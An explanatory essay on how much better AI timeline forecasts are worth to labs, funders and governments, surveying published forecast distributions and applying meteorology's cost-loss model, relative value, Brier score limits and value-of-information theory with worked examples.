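# How much better AI timeline forecasts are worth to decision makers

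## AI timelines, and what makes a forecast valuable

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, which is a stated level of ability or a stated effect on the world. A careful forecaster has a probability distribution over dates, with some chance that the milestone is reached in 2027, another chance for 2028, and so on into a tail that can run for decades, though people tend to quote a single year. The choice of milestone matters a great deal, because AI that can take over the work of programmers and AI that has taken over all work could easily arrive decades apart.

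AI laboratories, charitable funders and governments all make choices that seem to depend on AI timelines. Measuring the accuracy of timeline forecasts doesn't show how much better these decision makers would do if the forecasts were more accurate. Meteorologists noticed decades ago that a forecast can be very accurate and still help nobody, and they worked out how to distinguish a forecast's accuracy from its value.

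### A distribution with a long tail

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case of a timeline being mistaken for a date. It describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive, and many readers took the year in the title as the prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the page explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

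The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided, since a future milestone can be late by any amount but can't arrive before today. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, held earlier in 2026 for when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a one-in-ten chance that the milestone was more than 25 years away. Ord thinks a smart policy maker, once they understood the chart, would sum it up as "no idea when". He admits that this undersells the information in the chart, but he prefers it to "four years", which most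 people would hear as "between three and five".

Ord also divides the same distribution by US presidential term, giving 28 percent to the current term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that, and 24 percent to everything later. An official who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong one. Headlines tend to focus on the early end of the distribution. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Someone whose median is in the 2030s could agree with them, because the claim is only about the early tail.

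### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the one in Ord's example. Superintelligence usually means AI that does nearly everything better than people do. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several other dates that people mean when they talk about timelines, including a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

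In 2023, in the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them when machines would outperform humans at every task and when labor would be fully automated. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the answers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts and forecasters with strong records, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that beats an expert in the top 10 percent at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human costs.

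The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full distributions in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) superseded them on November 10. Three days later, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gave a date for superintelligence.

| Who, and when | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
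|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| LEAP panel, April to May 2026 | AGI, on the panel's definition | Median 2050 | Lee |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away | Forethought |
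| Eli Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10 percent by June 2027, median January 2030, 90 percent by October 2070 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10 percent by January 2027, median January 2029, 90 percent by January 2050 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10 percent by January 2027, median November 2027, 90 percent by April 2030 | Lifland and colleagues |
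| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Nikola Jurkovic, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median "perhaps" early 2028 | Jurkovic |

Some of this spread comes from how the milestones are defined. The 2023 researchers' forecasts for two similar-sounding milestones were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by saying that full automation requires firms to deploy the machines as well as someone to build them. They add that framing the same milestone differently can shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years. Some forecasts don't define their milestone. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* this October with "AGI 2027" and no further detail,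 and Lee reasonably asks how anyone will score it in a year.

But forecasts also differ for reasons other than definitions. The LEAP panel's AGI is, if anything, easier to reach than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, yet the panel's median is more than twenty years later than the date by which the AI Futures forecasters now give Top-Expert-Dominating AI roughly even odds. The August forecasts are a cleaner comparison, because three colleagues used the same modeling framework for the same milestone in the same month. Their medians are within 26 months of each other, but their 90 percent dates are forty years apart.

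Forecasts also become outdated quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The November revision was sharper, and its biggest cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests what AI systems can do and had unusual access to Anthropic, estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for some 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive distribution in their model, such a speedup had less than a 4 percent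 chance of happening by November.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's report, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. The AI Futures group ran other extrapolations, including from Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated and from self-reported productivity gains, and these put a Superhuman AI Researcher between late 2027 and mid 2028. The revision would therefore probably go in the same direction without METR's report, though Anthropic supplied some of the other data too. Mowshowitz accepts the direction but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below one half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasters have recently mostly underestimated the pace of progress, which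 is one reason not to dismiss the early dates.

The early dates in the AI Futures forecasts and in Jurkovic's also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They are estimates of how soon a milestone would come if the laboratories kept working at full speed.

### Quality and value

Judging whether these forecasts are good requires a definition of "good", and the standard one comes from meteorology. The meteorologist Allan Murphy had noticed that forecasters and their users kept misunderstanding each other about what makes a forecast good. His paper *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really believes, which Brooks and Doswell (1996) describe as the forecaster's best judgment. Someone who privately gives an event a 40 percent chance but publishes 70 percent to get attention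 fails on consistency, whatever happens afterwards. Quality is the match between forecasts and events. Value is the extra benefit, in money or anything else, that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can measure the forecasts' quality without knowing who read them. Measuring their value requires knowing what decision a particular person faces and how well that person would have done without them. So the same set of forecasts has a separate value for each user, and for many users that value is zero.

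Suppose a woman is giving a garden party on Saturday. She can rent a tent for $300 if she books by noon on Thursday, and she'll book it if the chance of rain looks higher than about one in three. On Wednesday the forecast is 50 percent, so she plans to book. If a better forecast then puts the chance at 80 percent, she books the tent anyway and the new forecast has gained her nothing. If it puts the chance at 5 percent, she skips the tent and saves the $300, minus a little for the remaining risk of rain. A perfect forecast on Friday is no use to her, because the deadline will have passed. None of these forecasts is any use to her neighbor, who is staying in all weekend and whose plans don't depend on the weather.

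A forecast is worth something only if it could change an action, and only as much as the change helps. On Wednesday the woman doesn't know whether the better forecast will come back at 80 or at 5. It's worth paying something for because it might come back at 5, even if it ends up at 80. She also has to be able to do something about rain. *Predictability past predictability present*, a study of weather prediction, similarly ties the value of a storm forecast to both its information content and people's ability to reduce the damage.

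Ord gives a small example of this from his own life. A new book takes about five years from planning until enough people have read it for it to have a real effect, and he used to think that AI would transform the world before then. When he checked this against his own distribution, he found only about a one in five chance of that happening within five years, and he decided that he had overrated the argument against writing. The distribution was vague (its 80 percent range covers most of a century), but it was precise enough for that choice. He would have drawn the same conclusion from a much narrower range of, say, twenty to forty years.

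Sarma and colleagues argue that the process of forecasting pulls scattered information together and clarifies options for longer-term preparation, much as defense planners can benefit from a scenario without agreeing on its probability. This benefit still fits the rule, because clearer options help only when someone prepares differently. But quite rough forecasts may provide part of this benefit, which would weaken the case for paying for accuracy. People disagree about whether forecasting deserves more money at all.

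### Three decision makers

A laboratory has to decide how much computing power to order, and commit money to chips, buildings and electricity, well before it can use them. The time between the decision and having the capacity in place is the lead time. If the laboratory orders too little and AI starts doing most of the research next year, it runs short when computing power is most useful. If it orders heavily and that milestone comes later than expected, it may be paying for capacity it can't use profitably. The right order depends heavily on the forecast probabilities for the next few years, but not on whether the 90 percent date is 2050 or 2070, which is most of the difference between Halstead's and Lifland's forecasts.

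A charitable funder choosing between spending now and spending later needs to consider how likely powerful AI is to arrive late. Money left invested can grow, and the funder may learn more about which projects work. But a grant meant to make the arrival of powerful AI safer achieves little if the AI arrives before the money is spent. A funder who shares Kokotajlo's August distribution, which reaches 90 percent by April 2030, would have trouble justifying a twenty-year endowment for that purpose, while one who shares Lifland's might want to hold some of the money back.

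A government's typical choice is whether to set up a regulator. Ministers have to draft a law, pass it and hire people who understand the technology, which can take longer than the government that starts the work stays in office. One reason to wait is that, as Ord points out, the leading companies, the core technology and the politics could all look different by 2035, and a regulator designed around today's laboratories might fit badly. Suppose ministers would set up the regulator if they saw at least a 20 percent chance of a dangerous milestone by 2030. A better forecast that moves their estimate from 30 percent to 70 percent is worth nothing for that decision, because they would set up the regulator either way, but it might be worth a lot for another decision, such as how many inspectors to hire. Governments also have a difficulty that the other two mostly don't, because the early dates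 in the table assume that nobody slows development down, and a government is one of the few actors that could. A minister considering that step needs to know how the dates would shift if she took it, and she can't learn that from a forecast that assumes she won't.

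## The cost-loss model: when a probability should trigger action

The woman with the garden party would book a $300 tent if the chance of rain looked higher than about one in three. That threshold makes sense if a rained-out party would cost her about $900, because at a one-in-three chance of rain, going without the tent would cost her $300 on average, the same as the tent.

Meteorologists call this reasoning the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. A precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. If the event happens and the decision maker hasn't taken the precaution, she loses a larger amount, L. Suppose for now the precaution prevents the whole loss.

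Let p be the probability of the event. Acting costs C for certain. Not acting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × L. So acting is cheaper whenever p × L is more than C, or in other words whenever

p > C/L.

C/L is the cost-loss ratio, and in this simplest version of the model it is also the action threshold. Only the ratio matters for the decision, so a city that can avoid a $900 million loss by spending $300 million should act at the same probability as the woman with the tent.

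### What a forecast saves

Suppose that, without a forecast, the decision maker knows only the base rate s, the share of occasions on which the event happens. Her best policy is then to act every time or never to act, whichever is cheaper. With a yes/no forecast, she can instead act only when forecasters predict the event. How well that works depends on the hit rate H (the share of events they predict) and the false alarm rate F (the share of non-events for which they wrongly predict the event).

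| Policy | Average expense per occasion |
|---|---|
| Always act | C |
| Never act | s × L |
| Act when forecasters predict the event | C × [s × H + (1 − s) × F] + L × s × (1 − H) |
| Act on perfect forecasts | s × C |

In the third row, the term in square brackets is the share of occasions on which she acts, rightly or wrongly, and the last term is the loss from events the forecasters missed. Even with perfect forecasts, she still pays for the precaution each time the event is coming.

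Relative value, V, is the saving from the forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one. Writing a for the cost-loss ratio and dividing everything by L gives

V = [min(a, s) − a × (s × H + (1 − s) × F) − s × (1 − H)] / [min(a, s) − s × a].

The term min(a, s) is the cost of always acting or never acting, whichever is lower. V is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than knowing the base rate. If V is negative, the decision maker would have done better to ignore the forecast.

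### One forecast, four users

Suppose an event happens on 20 out of 100 occasions, and forecasters have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. They catch 16 of the 20 events, miss 4, and raise false alarms on 16 of the 80 occasions when the event doesn't happen. Four users each stand to lose $100 per event, but their precautions cost different amounts. Their expenses over the 100 occasions are as follows.

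| Cost of precaution | C/L | Always act | Never act | Follow the forecast | Perfect forecast | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.02 | $200 | $2,000 | $464 | $40 | −1.65 |
| $10 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $720 | $200 | 0.35 |
| $20 | 0.2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,040 | $400 | 0.6 |
| $50 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 0 |

Every row uses the same forecast, but it gives one user 60 percent of the savings that perfect foresight would, and another user none. The user with the $2 precaution more than doubles her expenses by following the forecast, because four missed events cost her $400, while taking the precaution every time would have cost $200.

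The relative value is positive only for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.5. These limits are how often an event follows each kind of forecast: 4 times in 68 (about 6 percent) when the forecasters predict no event, and 16 times in 32 (50 percent) when they predict one. Users with a ratio below 0.06 should therefore act even after a "no", and users with a ratio above 0.5 shouldn't act even after a "yes". For both groups, the forecast has zero value if they ignore it, as they should, and negative value if they follow it.

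Forecasts are most valuable to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Richardson explains in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* that always acting and never acting cost this user the same, so the base rate doesn't help them choose. The relative value of the forecast at that point is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, H − F, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

An improvement in the forecast is also worth different amounts to different users. Suppose the forecasters can either raise their hit rate to 0.9 or cut their false alarm rate to 0.1. For the user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, either improvement raises the relative value to 0.7. The user at 0.1 would much prefer fewer misses, which raise her relative value from 0.35 to about 0.58, while fewer false alarms raise it only to 0.45. The user at 0.5 would prefer fewer false alarms, which bring her relative value to 0.4,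 compared with 0.1 for fewer misses. The user with the $2 precaution gains nothing from either improvement, since she should still protect herself every time.

Relative value is a share, so a high relative value can correspond to a small sum of money. Even a perfect forecast would save the user with the $2 precaution only $160 over 100 occasions on which $2,000 was at stake. When a precaution is very cheap compared with the loss, taking it every time provides most of the benefit, and forecasting when it will be needed adds very little.

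### Salting the M62

Thornes (2002) did this calculation in *The Quality and Value of Road Weather Forecasts* for a site on the M62 motorway in northern England. In the winter of 1995–96, the road surface there fell to 5°C or below on 77 nights. The Met Office forecast frost on 35 of those nights and was right on 29 of them. It missed frosts on 4 other nights. Overall, 87 percent of its forecasts were correct, just above the 86 percent target in British guidance.

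Thornes put the cost of salting the roads at £20,000 a night and the loss from a frost on unsalted roads at £160,000, a cost-loss ratio of 0.125. Salting on all 77 nights would have cost £1.54 million, following the forecasts cost £1.34 million, and following perfect forecasts would have cost £0.66 million. So forecasts that were 87 percent correct had a relative value of only 0.23. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the four missed frosts accounted for £560,000 of the £680,000 difference in cost between the actual and perfect forecasts. At these prices, the forecasters could have issued up to seven extra false alarms for each additional frost they caught without leaving the road authority worse off.

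Thornes's paper also shows how the wrong comparison can inflate a forecast's value. Including all 151 nights of the winter would have raised the relative value from 0.23 to 0.71, but only because the forecasts would then have been compared with salting the roads even on mild nights. Thornes warns against this, but a table in the same paper gives a relative value of 0.84 for a cost-loss ratio of 0.8, which also compares the forecasts with salting every night. At that ratio it would be cheaper never to salt, and compared with that policy the forecasts have a relative value of about 0.15. Anyone who puts a value on AI timelines can make the same mistake by assuming that, without them, a laboratory or a ministry would have chosen an obviously poor policy.

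### Rain forecasts and the ratios people have

Relative value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and it falls on either side. Richardson plotted this for European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, made five days ahead for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to 40 percent of the value of a perfect forecast from the center's single yes/no forecast. Users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, found the same pattern over Europe in the summer of 2014, for days with more than 5 mm of rain. The center had a much better model by then, but its single high-resolution forecast was still worthless to users at either end of the cost-loss range.

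That matters more because most users seem to have cost-loss ratios at the low end rather than in the middle. Their precautions tend to cost little compared with the losses they prevent. Richardson collected the few ratios that researchers had worked out for real decisions.

| Decision | Cost-loss ratio |
|---|---|
| Drying raisins | 0.03 |
| Orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01 to 0.12 |
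| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

All of these ratios are below 0.2. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a machine-learning weather model, similarly treats ratios of 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. The users in the table should therefore often act on a probability that most people would describe as "it probably won't happen". Forecasts may still be useful to them, because they worry about different weather from the rain in Richardson's curves, and the useful range of ratios shifts with the base rate.

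### Why probabilities serve more users

A forecaster who gives a yes/no forecast must decide how likely the event has to be before saying "yes". That threshold suits users who would act at the same probability, but it can suit others badly. Keith and Mason examined how badly in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*. Australian airport forecasters told them, to the nearest 10 percent, how likely it was that cloud or visibility would fall below the level at which arriving aircraft need extra fuel. The airline Qantas supplied the costs. On a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, a false alarm cost $1,390 and a miss cost $10,535 more than a correct warning would have, which gives a threshold of about 12 percent. For a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, the threshold was 0.8 percent.

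Flights from Singapore and Sydney could land in Melbourne within minutes of each other, and no single yes/no forecast could be right for both. The Melbourne forecasters predicted bad weather once they thought it was about 2 percent likely, because of what they thought a miss could lead to. This was far too cautious for the Singapore flight and not cautious enough for the Sydney one. Forecast errors cost the Singapore flight $231 on average. With the right threshold, they would have cost $135 using the forecasters' actual probabilities, which ran somewhat too high, and $128 using well-calibrated ones.

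So nearly all of that saving was available without better meteorology. Keith and Mason even say that, once the threshold is right, a drop in skill "does not matter all that much". Their claim is about one flight and one kind of weather, but Nelson and Winter (1960) had reached a similar view about four decades earlier in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*. They found that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable just by communicating them in a better form.

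ECMWF gets its probabilities from an ensemble, running its weather model many times from slightly different starting points. If 10 of 50 runs produce rain, the chance of rain is 20 percent, and each user can compare that number with her own threshold. Richardson found that in early 1998, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 could get 40 percent of the value of a perfect forecast from ECMWF's predictions of unusual warmth over Europe if she acted whenever the probability reached 10 percent. She would have got none of that value if she had waited until the probability passed 50 percent.

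AI weather models show the same pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that a single yes/no forecast for the next day was valuable only to users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble helped users with ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. The advantage was smaller for strong winds, where the single forecast helped users from 0.08 to 0.28 and the ensemble helped those from 0.04 to 0.25. Users with ratios between 0.25 and 0.28 were therefore better off with the yes/no forecast, which can happen when the ensemble's probabilities are imperfect.

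People who act at low probabilities also need finer forecasts. An ensemble of 50 runs can't produce a probability between 0 and 2 percent, so it's of little help to someone who needs to act at 1 percent. Richardson calculated that going from 10 runs to 50 helps nearly everyone, but that further runs mainly help users with low cost-loss ratios. For an event with a 1 percent base rate, Richardson found that several hundred runs could be worthwhile. Rounding the probabilities in AI timeline forecasts to the nearest 10 percent creates a similar problem for people who need to act at low probabilities.

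Published value curves usually show the most value that users could get from a forecast. For example, *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives relative values for the best threshold at each cost-loss ratio. It states that these are potential values, which a road authority using a threshold fixed in advance might not achieve.

### Why a good score can hide a useless forecast

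Forecasters are usually judged on the Brier score, including in most AI forecasting contests. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. The Brier skill score rescales this so that always forecasting the base rate gets 0 and a perfect forecaster gets 1.

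The Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), can be translated into money. Suppose each user stands to lose $1 and can prevent the loss by paying a fraction a of it, her cost-loss ratio. These ratios are evenly distributed from 0 to 1, and users act when a is below the forecast probability p. If the event happens, each user with a ratio above p is worse off by 1 − a than if she had acted, and the average regret across all users is (1 − p)²/2. If the event doesn't happen, each user with a ratio below p has wasted a, and the average regret is p²/2. In both cases, the average regret in dollars is half the Brier score.

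As Palmer and Richardson recount, Murphy showed in 1966 that the Brier skill score equals users' total saving from the forecasts as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them, provided that the users' cost-loss ratios are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. If most of the ratios are below 0.1, the total saving no longer reduces to a squared error. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves the same result for classifiers in general, and shows that the logarithmic score, the main alternative, puts more weight on ratios close to 0 and 1. That weighting suits rare events that cause large losses better, though it still won't match any particular group of users.

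The forecast in the worked example has a Brier skill score of about 0.26, if users read a "yes" as 50 percent and a "no" as 6 percent. All four users would misjudge the forecast's value to them if they relied on that score. Richardson studied a starker case, five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened on 2 percent of occasions. The Brier skill score was 0.06, which looks close to useless, but users with the most suitable (very low) cost-loss ratios could get about 60 percent of the value of a perfect forecast.

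Epidemiologists have found something similar for influenza. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a health authority would have saved by preparing according to forecasts from models that had competed to predict how bad each American flu season would be. The models' value had no clear relationship to their official accuracy ranking. Averaged over nearly the whole range of cost-loss ratios, the best of seven models had a relative value of 0.47 and the worst −2.6, and five of the seven were below zero. Part of the explanation is that the usual scores penalize overprediction and underprediction equally, whereas a health authority with a cheap precaution is better off with too many warnings than too few. The averages shouldn't be relied on heavily, because Gerlee and colleagues had no realistic range of ratios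 to average over and so weighted every ratio equally.

A variant of the Brier score measures the accuracy of whole distributions, such as AI timelines. ECMWF averages the Brier skill score over every possible rainfall amount to get its headline measure. For AI timelines, the average would be over dates. A good score would show that the forecaster was accurate in general, but not whether they could tell a 2 percent chance from an 8 percent chance of a milestone next year, which may be what a particular government needs to know.

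### Precautions that only partly work

Salt keeps a road clear, more or less. AI precautions are rarely that dependable, so the assumption that a precaution prevents the whole loss has to go. Suppose it averts only a share r of the loss. Acting now saves r × L if the event happens, and the rule becomes: act when

p > C / (r × L).

The probability threshold for taking a precaution is its cost divided by the loss it would avert. A precaution that costs 2 and averts 30 percent of a loss of 100 has a threshold of 2/30, or about 7 percent, compared with 2 percent if it averted the whole loss. If it averts only 10 percent of the loss, the threshold is 20 percent. If it averts less than 2 percent, it isn't worth taking even when the event is certain.

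Richardson shows that the formula for relative value still holds after this change, with the new threshold in place of C/L. In the worked example, the forecast was useless to a user whose precaution costs $2, because her threshold was too low for the forecast to affect her decision. If her precaution averts only 30 percent of the loss, her threshold rises to 7 percent, just inside the useful range, and the relative value becomes 0.1. Her average expense per occasion falls only from $16 to $15.84, and even perfect forecasts would reduce it only to $14.40, because most of the loss happens whatever she does.

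For AI decisions, the effectiveness of the precaution can easily matter more than the forecast. In August, all three of the AI Futures forecasters gave at least a 10 percent chance that an Automated Coder would exist by June 2027. Suppose a laboratory had a safeguard, with the numbers above, against some danger that such a system would bring. If the safeguard averted 30 percent of the harm, the laboratory should have prepared it whichever forecaster it believed, and further work on the forecast would not have helped with this decision. If it averted only 10 percent, a laboratory that trusted Lifland's forecast should have held off. Research on which figure was right would have been more useful to the laboratory than research on timelines.

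### Assumptions that AI decisions strain

The model allows only one yes/no choice, but decision makers in AI usually have more options. A laboratory can order some computing power now and more next year, and a minister can wait for the next forecast before acting. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, list the restriction to yes/no decisions among the main limitations of relative value, along with the assumption that users are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average expense. Risk aversion is fairly easy to add. A user who especially dreads the large loss will act at a lower probability than C/L, and the rest of the analysis stays the same if outcomes are measured by how she values them instead of in money.

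The size of the loss is harder to estimate. Even for flu, Gerlee and colleagues say that nobody can find an exact cost-loss ratio, although hospital bills and lost wages allow an estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would fully prevent a loss that one adviser puts at $10 billion and another at $1 trillion. The first adviser's threshold is 10 percent and the second's is 0.1 percent. If both accept a forecast of 3 percent, only the second will favor the safeguard, and revising the forecast to 2 or 5 percent won't change that.

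Decision makers can roughly estimate their threshold without putting a price on everything. Richardson (2022), in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, points out that users who have never calculated a cost or a loss still have a sense of how false alarms compare with misses. A minister could ask herself how many needless precautions she would accept to avoid one preventable disaster. If the answer is nine, her threshold is 10 percent.

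The cost-loss model assumes that the same decision comes up many times, which is the assumption AI timelines strain most. Hit rates, false alarm rates and base rates describe a long record, which road engineers can build in a single winter. The flu study had usable forecasts for only seven seasons, one of them severe, which is too few to say much about a model's hit rate. A milestone such as the full automation of AI research will happen at most once. The rule for acting still makes sense, because it requires only a probability, a cost and a loss. But relative value can't be calculated without a record, so a one-off decision needs another way of working out what a better forecast would be worth.

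## What information is worth in a one-off decision

A decision maker with no record to rely on can estimate the value of information from her own expectations. She lists the forecasts she might receive and how likely each one is, then works out what she would do after each. The value of the information is the average result of those choices, weighted by how likely each forecast is, minus the result she expects from choosing now.

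Suppose a laboratory could prepare a safeguard for $20 million. Without it, the laboratory would lose $100 million if AI reached a certain milestone within three years, and its managers put the probability of that at 0.3. Their action threshold is 20/100, or 0.2, so they should spend the $20 million rather than accept an expected loss of $30 million.

If someone could tell them for certain whether the milestone will arrive in time, they would spend the $20 million if the answer was yes and nothing otherwise. The chance of a yes is 0.3, so their average expense would fall to $6 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $14 million to them, and no forecast of this event can be worth more.

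Real forecasts fall somewhere in between.

| Possible forecasts | What the laboratory does | Average expense | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for certain (nothing new) | Prepares | $20 million | $0 |
| 0.25 or 0.35, equally likely | Prepares either way | $20 million | $0 |
| 0.1 or 0.5, equally likely | Prepares only at 0.5 | $15 million | $5 million |
| 0 (70 percent chance) or 1 (30 percent chance) | Prepares only at 1 | $6 million | $14 million |

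In every row the possible forecasts average 0.3. They have to, because managers who expected the forecast to average 0.4 should already believe 0.4.

The managers would learn something about AI from a forecast of 0.25 or 0.35, but they'd prepare the safeguard in both cases. If the forecast could be 0.1 or 0.5, its whole $5 million value would come from the possibility of 0.1, since 0.5 wouldn't change their plan. At 0.1, the managers would skip the $20 million safeguard and accept an average loss of $10 million. That saves $10 million on average, and they expect it to happen half the time. For a laboratory that started below the threshold, all the value would come from forecasts above it.

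The starting probability also limits how much managers can gain from better information. Perfect information would be worth $16 million to managers who started at the threshold of 0.2, but only $4 million to those who started at 0.8, because they would usually learn that they were right to prepare. People who are already confident that a milestone is close therefore gain little from a better forecast, at least for decisions like this one.

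The $5 million forecast has a relative value of 5/14, or about 0.36, and the formula from the cost-loss model gives the same answer. The only change is that the hit rate and false alarm rate now come from the managers' beliefs about the forecaster. The method's main weakness is that these beliefs may be wrong. If the managers think a forecaster could move their probability to 0.1 or 0.5, but she mostly repeats what they already know, they will overpay, and they won't be able to tell from a single decision.

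### Why a small improvement can be worth nothing

Suppose the new forecast will move the managers' probability up or down by some amount d, with equal chances. As long as d is 0.1 or less, the lower forecast doesn't fall below the threshold and the information is worth nothing. Beyond that point, the lower forecast saves 20 − 100 × (0.3 − d), and it comes half the time, so in millions of dollars the information is worth

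50d − 5.

Doubling the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its value from nothing to $5 million, the figure in the table. The largest possible shift, 0.3, is worth $10 million. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* describes the same shape in a more general setting, where the line is made of straight segments and bends upward wherever the decision maker's action changes.

A laboratory with more options would benefit from smaller improvements in its forecasts. Suppose it could also buy a partial safeguard that costs $5 million and averts 40 percent of the loss. This is the best choice when the probability is between 0.125 and 0.25. A forecast that moves the managers' probability to either 0.2 or 0.4 would then be worth $1.5 million, because at 0.2 they would switch to the partial safeguard. So small improvements in AI timeline forecasts should be worth more to people who can adjust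 their plans in small steps than to those who face a single yes/no choice.

The shape also affects how much information people buy. Suppose the laboratory with the single safeguard must pay forecasters $3 million for each 0.1 of d. Its best purchase is the largest shift, which costs $9 million and is worth $10 million. If the price rises to $3.5 million for each 0.1, the same forecast costs $10.5 million and the laboratory should buy nothing. It should never buy a small improvement, whatever the price.

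Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that something similar happens under fairly general conditions. They ranked sources of information by a quantity that starts at zero, where the source reveals nothing, and showed that the first small amount can have no marginal value. Unless the information is useless in any quantity, its value must then grow at an increasing rate over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists some consequences: buyers won't want small quantities, their demand will jump as the price changes, and people will tend to specialize in producing information.

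Radner and Stiglitz assumed that there are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many signals that a decision maker might see. The other conditions concern what happens near zero:

- The chance of each signal has to change smoothly as the quantity of information rises from zero.
- The decision maker's best action has to change continuously too, and with no information it has to be the same whatever signal she sees.

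Under these conditions, a little information usually moves her beliefs a little, and she adjusts her action a little. But her original action was the best one given what she knew, and small departures from a best action make almost no difference to the result. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives a simpler reason for cases with only a few possible actions. Each action is best over a range of probabilities, so if her beliefs move slightly within that range, she still takes the same action.

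### How general the result is

Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, but found that its conditions are strong and that it can fail without them. It fails, for example, when a decision maker starts out indifferent between the options. If the laboratory's managers began at exactly 0.2, a shift of d would be worth 50d million dollars, however small d was, because any drop would change their decision.

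The theorem can also fail when a small amount of information means a small chance of learning the truth. The value of the information is then proportional to that chance, however small the chance is. If an investigation has a 10 percent chance of settling the question and otherwise reveals nothing, it's worth a tenth of $14 million to the laboratory, or $1.4 million. A 1 percent chance is worth $140,000.

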